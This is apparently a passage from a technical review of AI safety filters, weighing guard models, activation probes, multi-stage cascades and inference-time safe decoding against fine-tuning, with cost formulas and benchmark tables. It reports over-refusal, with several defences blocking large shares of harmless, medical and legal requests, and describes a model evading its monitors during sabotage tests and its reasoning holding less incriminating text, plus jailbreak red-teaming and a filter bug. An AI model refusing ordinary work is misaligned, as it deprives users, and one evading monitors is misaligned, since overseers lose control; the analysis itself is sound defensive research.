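The two versions need very different harm weights (λ) to be worth adding. Suppose that one helpful answer in 10,000 would give real help with a weapon without a filter, and that the refusal figures are false-block rates. The prototype would then be worth adding only if λ were above about 4,600. The threshold for the second version is about 40, which corresponds to blocking any answer with more than a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, and many people would accept that for weapons.

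Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on average, so chemists and chemistry students get many of the extra refusals. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised the catch rate on their jailbreak data, within limits on false alarms. If that data included the test attempts, the 95% catch rate is slightly optimistic.

When applied to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the improved method stopped more of the replayed attacks than the prototype did and had a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. But those attacks were not designed to defeat the improved filters, so the method's advantage in robustness is less certain than its lower refusal rate. Anthropic has since replaced this design with the probes and two-stage filter of *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

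### Defences that block the wrong requests

The defences that an operator can add to an open model do not typically perform this well. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six small open-weight models from 2024. They measured how many of the unsafe requests in XSTest each model answered, and how many harmless requests it refused. The harmless requests were ordinary questions from real users in the Open Assistant dataset and XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses.

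The next table covers five of the defences, with results averaged over the six models. It counts only complete refusals of harmless requests.

| Defence | How it works | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming but safe requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 19% | 2% | 5% |
| Self-Exam | The model checks its own answer | 17% | 4% | 13% |
| SmoothLLM | The model answers several altered copies of the request | 17% | 3% | 9% |
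| PPL | A rule blocks requests with improbable wording | 18% | 44% | 17% |
| Retokenization | The system splits the request into unusual tokens | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Self-Defend | The model examines the request before answering | 2% | 27% | 43% |

PPL, Retokenization and Self-Defend cause the most refusals of harmless requests, and only Self-Defend makes models much safer. Its effect on these refusals differs so much between models that an average would be misleading for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On Llama, it cut unsafe answers from 7.5% to 1.5% and raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1.6% to 4.4%. On Mistral, it cut unsafe answers from 28% to 1% but raised those refusals from 2% to 67.7%.

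Results for Self-Exam, a self-filter, match the CoSAlign finding on a different test. The filter did not measurably reduce harm from Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 7.5% of unsafe requests with or without it. But the model's refusal rate on safe requests that sound alarming rose from 4.8% to 19.2% with the filter.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* recommends PPL as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, largely because it left scores on mathematics and other academic tests almost unchanged. This recommendation is hard to accept because, in the paper's own results, PPL blocked between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on every model and barely reduced unsafe answers. The blocking rate is nearly the same across models because PPL evaluates only the request. It probably lets exam questions through because they are carefully worded.

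The study's other main recommendation, for applications with moderate risk, is to check the output with a guard such as Llama Guard. This did little harm on the refusal tests, where complete refusals by the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models changed by no more than 1.6 points on either set of harmless requests. But it reduced the average share of unsafe requests answered only slightly, from 18.5% to 17.7%.

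The share rose by about 2 points for two of the models after the researchers added Llama Guard. An output filter can't make a model answer more unsafe requests, so the rise must come from random variation in the answers or from the judge's labels. Other 2-point differences in the benchmark could easily be noise too.

Llama Guard reduced helpfulness more on specialist questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law, while its mathematics score hardly changed. Mistral and Qwen showed the same pattern, plausibly because the guard treats medical and legal answers as forbidden advice, even in a multiple-choice test. An operator who measured refusals only on general requests would miss this drop, which could be a serious problem for a medical or legal service.

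### Whether the gains survive new kinds of request

In use, a filter receives requests unlike those in its training data, and tests built from familiar categories can hide how much worse it performs on unfamiliar ones. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured this effect for safety routers, which send each request to the model that seems least likely to give a harmful answer. These routers face a prediction problem similar to that of an input filter.

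Their main dataset, from the HELM Safety benchmark, contains responses from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They tested routers on two kinds of split. One divided the requests at random, so the training and test sets covered the same categories. The other held out whole categories for testing, so the test set contained kinds of harm the router had not been trained on.

The router's AUROC was 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones. AUROC is the probability that the router rates a randomly chosen harmful case as riskier than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The router used only word frequencies, but using a far larger language model to read the cases raised the score on new categories only to 0.69. A modern guard should do better than either, since it is trained to recognise harm directly. Even so, the drop is large enough that a catch rate measured on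 familiar prompts may not hold for new ones.

The shift also changed whether routing appeared worthwhile. Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model, but they often pick that model after seeing the test results, whereas an operator would have to choose beforehand. Picking in hindsight gives the single model an unrealistically low harm rate, which is the "false floor" of the title. With random splits, this lowered the rate by only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, and the router still beat the single model. With whole categories held out, it lowered the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points, and the router did worse than the single model.

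When Bhatti and Vaddina instead used the training data to choose the single model, the router scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher on average, but the median difference was zero. In most cases the router had learned to send every request to the model the operator would have chosen anyway.

Researchers can make the same mistake with filters. If they try five filters, or fifty thresholds, and report the best result on the test set, the winner's margin will be partly luck. They can avoid this by choosing the filter on one set of categories and measuring it on another. By this standard, the second Constitutional Classifiers test is only partly reassuring, because it used new jailbreak techniques on a subject the filters had already encountered.

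The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven safety datasets, and only three met the statistical criterion they had set in advance. The size also depends heavily on the choice of judge. With all 44 models available, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two judges flagged it, but 1.2 points with one of those judges alone.

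They also tested 96 cascades in which a cheap model answers first and passes some requests to a more expensive one. They compared each cascade with the best result from choosing fixed models for the same planned budget. Only 16 cascades had less harm than this baseline on new data, by at most 0.47 percentage points, and six of those went over budget in practice. Of the 13 cascades that kept their usefulness, 12 saved money because the cheap model was good enough alone. In the other one, passing requests to the expensive model reduced harm by 5.7 points.

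These small margins are evidence against elaborate ways of choosing between models, but much weaker evidence against defending a single model. On AgentDojo, the strongest defence against planted instructions cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 47.7% to 6.8% on one family of attacks. On the same benchmark, a perfect router that chose a model before the agent started work would have gained at most two points.

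Deliberate attackers can cause a worse shift than new topics do. In another set of agent tasks, harm occurred in 0.4% of runs in which the agent warned about the malicious content and 63% of runs in which it didn't. A filter that relied on these warnings would look excellent in that comparison, but an attacker who knew which model was in use could lower GPT-5.4's warning rate from 22.6% to 3.0%. The same judge labeled both the warnings and the harm in the first comparison, which may have exaggerated the contrast in harm rates, but a separate word-based check confirmed the drop in warnings.

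### When one failure is very costly

Uncertainty about these error rates matters less when the harm weight λ is very high. If new attacks halved the catch rate of the second version of Constitutional Classifiers to 47%, and unfamiliar topics tripled its false-block rate to 1.1%, λ would have to exceed about 240, rather than 40, for the filter to be worth adding. This again assumes that one helpful answer in 10,000 gives real help with a weapon. An operator who values one prevented harmful answer at 10,000 good ones would keep the filter either way, but one who values it at a few hundred would need accurate error rates to decide.

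Layering helps most when a disaster requires many successes in a row. A filter that looks mediocre on single questions can still be a serious obstacle to a long project. Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of steps, each of which needs information from the language model. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best attacker's success on six of ten questions. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten detailed answers only 0.6% of the time.

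The independence assumption favours the filter, since a method that works on one step may well work on the next. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time. The 4,720 hours of human attacks are better evidence of how filters hold up against repeated attempts than any success rate per prompt, because the attackers could learn from their failures and try again.

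Even so, that trial revealed a weakness outside the filters. One report at first seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the output filter had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Measuring the filter's catch rate alone would not have revealed the problem, so an operator for whom one failure would be very serious has to test the complete system. The researchers expected further testing to expose more vulnerabilities and recommended combining the filters with quick repairs and monitoring for new jailbreaks.

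## What a cascade costs and when fine-tuning alone is the better choice

The second version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, and an operator pays that kind of cost on every request. A developer pays for fine-tuning once, and the model then costs about as much to run as before. A filter can therefore be a cheaper way than fine-tuning to remove harm from a service with few users, but it can become more expensive as the number of users grows.

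### The cost of each request

If a filter costs f per request and fine-tuning costs T, the filter's total running cost passes the cost of training once the number of requests N exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{T}{f}.$$

The value of f varies widely between guard models. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) timed three guards of about 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The F1 scores are averages over ten tests of harmful prompts and responses.

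| Guard | What it does before giving a label | Time per query | Tokens per query | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | Nothing | 111 ms | 4 | 75.6 |
| CoLaGuard | Six steps of hidden computation | 342 ms | 13 | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner | Writes out its reasoning | 4,408 ms | 289 | 83.8 |

This example uses invented prices of $2.50 an hour for the chip and $100,000 for fine-tuning, and assumes that each query occupies the chip for the whole measured time. Llama Guard 3 would then cost about $0.00008 per request, and its total cost would exceed that of fine-tuning after 1.3 billion requests. CoLaGuard would reach that point after about 420 million requests and GuardReasoner after about 33 million. At 10 million requests a day, this would take about 130 days, 42 days and three days, respectively. Operators can usually process many requests at once, which would lower f and lengthen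 all three periods.

Training is a one-off cost only while the rules and the model stay the same. Sai and colleagues point out that alignment training is costly to update after deployment. A developer who retrains regularly should compare T/f with the number of requests between training rounds. If the service in the example retrained every 30 days, training would cost about $0.00033 per request, more than CoLaGuard costs. A guard that takes its rules from a written list may need only a new list when the rules change, although a new kind of rule can require new training data for the guard too.

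For a model that already has safety training, T is already spent, and the operator only has to decide whether the filter's benefit exceeds its price. Let v be the amount the operator would pay for one fully helpful, safe answer. With S and U as averages per request, the filter is worth its cost when

$$v(\lambda cU - bS) > f.$$

This is the earlier break-even condition with a price added. In the invented tuned-model example, the filter raised the score at λ = 3 from 370 to 393 per 1,000 requests, or by 0.023 per request. If v is one cent, the operator can spend up to 0.023 cents per request on the filter before it loses money. A filter with those error rates would be worth adding at Llama Guard 3's price of 0.008 cents and would roughly break even at CoLaGuard's 0.024 cents. GuardReasoner's price of 0.31 cents is about 13 times the break-even price.

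An output filter can also add delay. Chat services normally show an answer as the model writes it. If the model starts writing after half a second and finishes after ten, a filter that needs the complete answer makes the user wait ten seconds for the first word, plus the filter's own running time. Llama Guard 3's running time is barely noticeable, but GuardReasoner takes more than four seconds. A streaming filter avoids most of the wait by scoring the answer as the model writes it, but the user may see the harmless-looking start of an answer that the filter later stops.

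A multi-stage filter lowers the average cost by running the expensive checker on only part of the traffic. If the first stage costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and the escalation rate is e, the cost per request is

$$f = c_1 + e\,c_2,$$

and the first stage accounts for a share $c_1/(c_1+e\,c_2)$ of it. Gupta and colleagues' formula for a small model backed by a large one has the same form. The cost can never fall below $c_1$, so escalating less traffic stops helping once the first stage dominates the total. The arrangement can also lose accuracy, because the second stage never sees an unsafe answer that the first stage has passed. Operators therefore set the first stage to escalate generously.

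### The argument for fine-tuning alone

The case for leaving out the filter has four premises.

1. A filter adds cost, and often delay, to every request.
2. The filter that the operator can afford is weak.
3. A weak filter lowers the combined score of a well-tuned model.
4. The harm that remains without a filter is tolerable.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If a filter lowers the score at the operator's harm weight λ, it isn't worth adding even if it is free. Cost is decisive only when the filter raises the score by too little to justify its price. The fourth premise is closely tied to the third, because an operator who finds the remaining harm tolerable is in effect using a low λ, which makes a filter more likely to lower the score.

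Nearly any filter adds computing, but the amount may be too small to matter. An input filter also saves some computing each time it blocks a request, though not much when harmful requests are rare.

The second premise depends on accurate filters needing a lot of compute. That fits the choice between Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner, where eight more points of F1 took 40 times as long. It fits less well when a checker that uses very little compute can handle most of the traffic and pass on only the doubtful cases.

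The main evidence for the third premise is the CoSAlign experiment, in which a self-filter lowered the fine-tuned model's score at λ = 1. But that filter would have been worth adding at any λ above about 3, and a separately trained guard can do much better, as WildGuard did on the fine-tuned Tulu 2. Developers can also try to make the two safeguards fail on different inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the model to handle biological requests safely in a separate process from its classifiers. "Weak" in the third premise therefore has to mean that b/c is too high for the model and the operator's λ, which isn't necessarily true of a small or cheap filter.

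The fourth premise is the hardest to establish by testing, because a small test can miss rare failures and people who want harmful answers will look for those failures. The harm can also fall on people who had no say in the operator's choice of λ, such as the victims of a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan. By contrast, an unwanted beer in a publisher's own story mostly harms the publisher.

### Two stages, and then a probe

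Anthropic's January 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best test of the first two premises because it reports both cost and the effect on real traffic. The researchers began with an exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, that reads the request and the answer together. It cost 50% more than the separate input and output filters it replaced.

They then built a two-stage filter. Its second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and its first stage was an internal model about a third as large and as expensive. The small model read all the traffic and escalated about 10% of it. With the second stage's cost set to 1, the formula gives

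$$f = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

of which the first stage accounts for 77%. That is the share that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

The two-stage filter used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but more of that saving came from a newer model and better-engineered software than from the two stages. Replacing the old classifier with the updated one would have cut compute threefold without any first stage. The two stages therefore cut it by a further factor of about 1.8, compared with the 2.3 that the formula implies. Rounding in the published figures may explain some of the difference.

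Escalating less traffic could not have saved much more, because the first stage alone would still have cost 77% as much. The researchers instead replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which reads the internal states of the model it guards. In their example using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. With a probe as the first stage, $c_1$ is close to zero and the cost is almost entirely $e\,c_2$.

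The final system put a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

| System | Cost, relative to the separate filters | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The version with a probe cost about an eighth as much as the two-stage filter and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. If the separate filters added about as much to Claude's running cost as those in the first study did, the final system would add less than 1%. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different models and filters, but it suggests that cost is no longer a serious objection for a developer in Anthropic's position.

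The 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. It is far below the 0.38% increase in refusals in the first study, though slightly above the rates for the exchange classifier and the earlier two-stage filter. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-block rate would be about 0.05%. If one helpful answer in 10,000 gives real help with a weapon, as assumed earlier, and the filter again catches 95% of those answers, it would be worth adding at any λ above about 5, compared with about 40 for the first study's version.

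### How such a small classifier can work

A probe of this kind is just a weighted sum of numbers, yet it can compete with a fine-tuned language model. Much of its accuracy comes from how the researchers trained it. The probe has to score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. An ordinary training loss would therefore penalise the probe for correctly scoring the opening of an answer as harmless if the answer later became harmful.

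The researchers dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the probe's raw score over a window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token t and $\ell_t$ is the ordinary classification loss there, they then minimised

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get very little weight, so it can call a harmless opening harmless without much penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm gets a large weight. This matters because a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

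The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, then tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful content. The probe missed fewer harmful answers than the two-stage filter's small language model and slightly more than the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which the 0.1% rate does not show because it was set on ordinary chats.

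Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. The two ranked exchanges less similarly than two separate language models did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the classifier missed. For escalated exchanges, the final system gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers using the test data, which slightly overstates the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

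### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google DeepMind, in a study limited to requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared probes on Gemini's internal states with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, that classified each request. A monitor about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of a service, whereas the probes cost over 10,000 times less than the language-model classifiers.

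The researchers' main measure is a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The error was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6% for the probe they selected, and 3.7% for Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper language model. Sending Flash the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone.

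They also report that combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, an 8% escalation rate would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash, so the two figures probably describe different settings or count cost differently. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so it is safer to conclude that the combination is about as accurate as Flash and far cheaper.

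Miss rates also varied by type of attack, which the average does not show. The probe and Flash each missed about 9% of short attack requests. For attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%, and for attacks disguised as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Escalation can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe is uncertain, because a request it confidently classifies as harmless is not sent to Flash.

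Very long prompts caused the largest failures. A simple probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden among large amounts of computer code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe, which takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, missed only 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so a probe that is almost free to run can still be expensive to build.

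### Keeping escalation within a budget

An operator may need to know in advance how much the expensive stage will cost. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, offer a method for choosing an escalation threshold with a statistical guarantee on the budget. It uses two probes, one to judge the request and one to predict whether a larger model, the expert, would judge it better. If y is the correct label for request x, the benefit of calling the expert is

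$$P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x).$$

The system doesn't have access to y when it is in use, so the second probe learns to predict this difference from labelled examples. SafeRoute's router works on the same principle but predicts only whether the larger guard is right and the smaller one wrong.

Escalating requests based on the predicted benefit of escalation can work better than escalating those for which the safety probe's rating is uncertain. In one example, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the safety probe rated the request as low-stakes with high confidence. A rule based on uncertainty would have accepted that rating, but the second probe predicted that the expert would rate the request differently and escalated it.

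To set the threshold, the method tries a series of candidates on held-out examples, starting with those that escalate least, and stops at the first one that fails a statistical test. With e(τ) as the escalation rate at threshold τ, and α as the budget, the result satisfies

$$P\big(e(\tau) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Pona and colleagues set δ to 0.1, for 90% confidence. With 500 held-out examples and an escalation budget of 10%, a threshold would pass only if no more than about 40 examples, or 8%, were escalated. The 2-percentage-point margin allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of examples grows.

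A filter can always meet a budget by escalating nothing, so this guarantee doesn't ensure that the filter catches much harm. The method can instead guarantee a maximum error rate and then use as few expert calls as possible. It may then find no acceptable threshold, but the operator at least learns that this pair of classifiers isn't good enough.

With a budget of 35% and a strong expert, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the older rule of escalating the most uncertain requests. When the expert was usually worse than the probe, calling the expert more often could make the results worse. In that case the method did not use its whole budget, while the older rule always did.

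A budget of 35% is about six times the escalation rate in Anthropic's final system, partly because half of the test requests were high-stakes, whereas almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. The guarantee assumes that future requests resemble the held-out ones, so a new product feature or a wave of attacks could put the system over budget.

### Who can use these methods

A probe needs the model's internal states. The company that runs the model has them, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves. A business that rents a model through an API normally receives only text, so it can't add a probe, though it may benefit from one that the provider runs. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new one.

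*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* describes another method with the same requirement. It attaches small trainable modules, called adapters, that reuse the main model's computations. Some adapters classify content and others make the model's own answers safer, and the system can strengthen the second kind when the first detects a risk. The method preserved 98% of the model's score on a test of general helpfulness, 8 percentage points more than standard safety fine-tuning did. It combines training with filtering, because the safety training takes full effect only when a request seems to need it.

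Operators who see only text need a better guard model, and CoLaGuard is an attempt to build one. Sai and colleagues first trained it to write out its reasoning before giving a label, as GuardReasoner does. In later rounds they replaced one written step at a time with a hidden step, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself without producing any text. The finished guard takes six hidden steps and then gives its label. It matched GuardReasoner's average F1 and was 13 times faster.

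The hidden steps account for only part of CoLaGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3. The same trained model had an F1 of 83.8 with six hidden steps and 80.9 with none, compared with 75.6 for Llama Guard 3. About two thirds of the improvement must come from other differences, probably including the training data. CoLaGuard takes about three times as long as Llama Guard 3, so an accurate text-only guard is still slower than a weak one, but the difference is much smaller than it was.

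New hardware may lower the cost further. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate that their company's planned chip, which nobody has manufactured yet, would run a guard model 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia B300.

The second premise is therefore weak for a developer that can build a probe and a good classifier to back it up, but more plausible for a small business that rents its model and can only add an off-the-shelf guard.

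### Why agents are still expensive to filter

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages, and a filter may have to check each one. If the filter rereads the whole record after every step, its computation grows faster than the length of the task. For example, if an agent takes 20 steps of 500 tokens each, the record is 10,000 tokens long, but the filter processes 105,000 tokens in total. Reusing stored computations from earlier steps can avoid much of this repetition.

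False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task, so a false-block rate that would be acceptable in a chatbot can make an agent unreliable. If a guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of harmless 20-step tasks.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, measured the extra computing on 286 coding tasks, using an agent built on the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Adding either Llama Guard 3 or GuardAgent, a guard that checks the agent's proposed actions, roughly quadrupled the number of tokens per task, because each defence made an extra model call around every tool use. Token counts may overstate the added cost, since a small guard's tokens may be cheaper than the agent's. GuardAgent ran on the same model as the agent, so adding it probably raised the cost about as much as the token count.

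Their own defence adds written security rules, drawn from earlier failures, to the agent's instructions. It used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent because the agent refused harmful tasks early instead of completing them. The comparison leaves out the tokens a model uses to review every finished task for new failures. The saving would also be smaller in ordinary use, where there are fewer harmful tasks to cut short.

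OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, says that the company monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers, "with significant compute cost". The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as they happen and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. It looks for signs of misalignment, such as unauthorised actions, while separate safeguards deal with misuse by users.

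OpenAI added the monitor as an extra layer, not because training had failed, and calls alignment the "primary lever". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. But Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, so a single failure could do far more damage. In the break-even condition, U fell while λ rose.

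Paying more doesn't guarantee a reliable filter. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning, which is part of what the monitor reads, was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. An operator who can afford only a weaker monitor will probably miss more.

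### Deployments that satisfy all four premises

The publisher in the CoSA example comes close to satisfying all four. If it rents a model that the provider has fine-tuned to follow the publisher's rule against alcoholic drinks, it can't access the model's internal states and so can't use a probe. An off-the-shelf guard has probably never learned that rule and may block harmless stories set in bars. An editor can remove any alcoholic drinks that the model still includes. If the model follows written rules as well as gpt-oss-120b did on the CoSApien prompts, a filter would also have very little harm to remove.

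Fine-tuning alone is probably also the better choice for a tool that summarises a company's own documents for its staff, and for a small model that runs on a phone with no room for a second one. The same may be true of software that suggests the next few words as someone types, because users could notice even a tenth of a second of delay. Each case depends on harmful outputs doing only minor harm and on few users having a reason to seek them out.

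A medical advice service can satisfy the first three premises and fail the fourth. A generic guard could easily make such a service worse, as Llama Guard did when Llama 3.1 8B answered health questions. But dangerous medical advice isn't tolerable, so the operator still needs a filter, one trained on medical conversations, and should offer a narrower service until it has one.

The better choice can also differ between kinds of harm within one service. Anthropic's classifiers guard against help with weapons, where λ is very high and a flag rate of 0.05% is a small drawback. The same company could reasonably rely on training alone to keep its model from being rude.

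An operator who is unsure about the third premise can test it with a shadow deployment, in which the filter labels real answers for a few weeks without blocking any. People then check a sample of the helpful answers it flagged. If 20 out of 100 are really unsafe, and the safe and unsafe ones are about equally helpful, blocking the flagged answers would raise the combined score at any λ above 4. The operator can then subtract the filter's running cost, which the trial also measures, from that gain.

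## What the system does with a flagged response

A safety cascade usually replaces a blocked answer with a refusal, which is useless to a user whose request was harmless. The system could instead generate another answer, pass the request to a different model, or give only the part of the answer that its rules allow. In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave a chatbot a filter that changed the subject. A false alarm loses only the difference in value between the blocked answer and its replacement, so a better replacement reduces the loss from the same filter errors.

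Suppose the replacement for a blocked safe answer keeps a share r of its value, where r is 0 for a refusal. The loss from false blocks falls from bS to (1 − r)bS, so adding the filter changes the score by

$$\lambda cU-(1-r)bS,$$

and the break-even condition becomes

$$\frac{b}{c}<\frac{\lambda U}{(1-r)S}.$$

In the invented example of the tuned model, the filter removed 25 harmful answers and 52 good ones per 1,000 requests, which lowered the score by 27 at λ = 1. If replacements keep 80% of a good answer's value, the 52 false blocks lower the score by only about 10, and the filter produces a net gain of about 15. The break-even λ falls from 2.1 to 0.4. At λ = 1, the filter breaks even if replacements keep about 52% of the value.

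A better replacement also justifies a stricter filter. The probability of harm at which blocking becomes worthwhile falls from 1/(1 + λ) to (1 − r)/(1 − r + λ). At λ = 1, an r of 0.8 lowers it from 50% to about 17%.

These formulas assume that the replacement is harmless. If it keeps a share k of the harm in the unsafe answers it replaces, the change in the score is

$$\lambda(1-k)cU-(1-r)bS.$$

When k equals r, both terms shrink in the same proportion, so a filter that lowered the score with refusals still lowers it, but by less. To raise the score, its replacements must preserve a larger share of the help than of the harm. Si and colleagues' model illustrates the risk, since steering users towards safer information doubled its unsafe help.

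### Searching for a safer answer

Resampling can exceed the upper bound for an oracle filter that can only refuse, because another sample may be both safe and helpful. Guided decoding instead steers the response as the model writes it. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested a guided decoding method called InferenceGuard on two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. The experiment therefore gives some idea of what guided decoding adds to safety training.

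InferenceGuard gives each answer a harm budget of 10 points. A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF evaluates the text as it grows, and the system subtracts each new cost from the remaining budget z:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-\text{cost}_t}{\gamma}.$$

Here γ is a discount factor of 0.999. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, so an answer that has used up its budget can't recover and the search can abandon it.

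The model writes 128 candidate continuations, each 32 tokens long. The system keeps the most promising quarter, extends those, and repeats. It judges unfinished answers with a critic of about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the model's internal states, as an activation probe does. The critic predicts whether an answer will finish within its budget and how helpful it will be. If no candidate looks safe, the system tries again without the tokens that the failed candidates used.

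In the next table, reward is a model's rating of helpfulness, and the safety rate is the share of answers that stayed within the budget. The best-of-N methods generate N complete answers and pick one. The "penalty" version picks the answer with the highest reward after subtracting a multiple of its cost. The "budget" version penalises only answers that exceed the budget.

| Model | Method | Reward | Safety rate | Seconds per answer |
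|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca | None | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Best of 500, budget | 7.78 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver | None | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver | Best of 200, penalty | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Beaver | Best of 200, budget | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard raised the safety rate of Beaver, which already had safety training, by 24 percentage points. It also raised Beaver's reward by 4.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Alpaca. A plausible reason is that most of Beaver's candidates were already safe, so the search could select for helpfulness, while safe answers were harder to find among Alpaca's. Safety training seems to have made search more useful here, although it tends to make refusal filters less useful.

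The 100% safety rate needs the same caution as an oracle cascade's zero rate of unsafe help, because the same cost model guided the search and scored the results. The "almost surely safe" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about an ideal policy that solves the budget problem exactly. The practical search only approximates that policy, and on Alpaca it exceeded the budget 9% of the time.

A method can also have a high safety rate but give useless answers. ARGS, an older method that chooses one token at a time, reached a 98.4% safety rate on Beaver when the cost model guided it, but its reward was 0.01. In the published examples, its answers trail off into ungrammatical fragments.

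InferenceGuard's main drawback is that it is slow. It took 39 seconds per answer on Beaver, about 32 times as long as the model alone, although this was on old Nvidia V100 chips. An operator could reduce the average delay by running the search only when a filter flags the first answer. If that happened for 5% of requests, the average delay would be about two seconds, but the affected users would still wait 39 seconds, and the search would not correct harmful answers the filter missed.

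### Choosing the penalty

On Beaver, the fixed penalty did worse than the budget on both safety and reward. Ji and colleagues explain the lower reward by saying that the penalty makes safe answers needlessly safer. They had set the penalty by hand, whereas Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe a way to calibrate it. Their method, LARA, gives an answer y to a request x the score

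$$R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y),$$

where R is the predicted helpfulness and C the predicted harm. As in Safe RLHF, λ follows from a limit on average harm.

To find the smallest λ that meets the harm limit, the researchers collected 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Under the selection rule they analyse, raising λ never increases the average harm, so a binary search finds this value quickly. They then took a cautious estimate from the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

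With Llama 3.2 3B, a limit of −4 on the cost model's scale, where lower means safer, required a λ of about 0.6. A limit of −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17. No λ could meet a limit of −5, because selection can't produce an answer safer than those the model writes.

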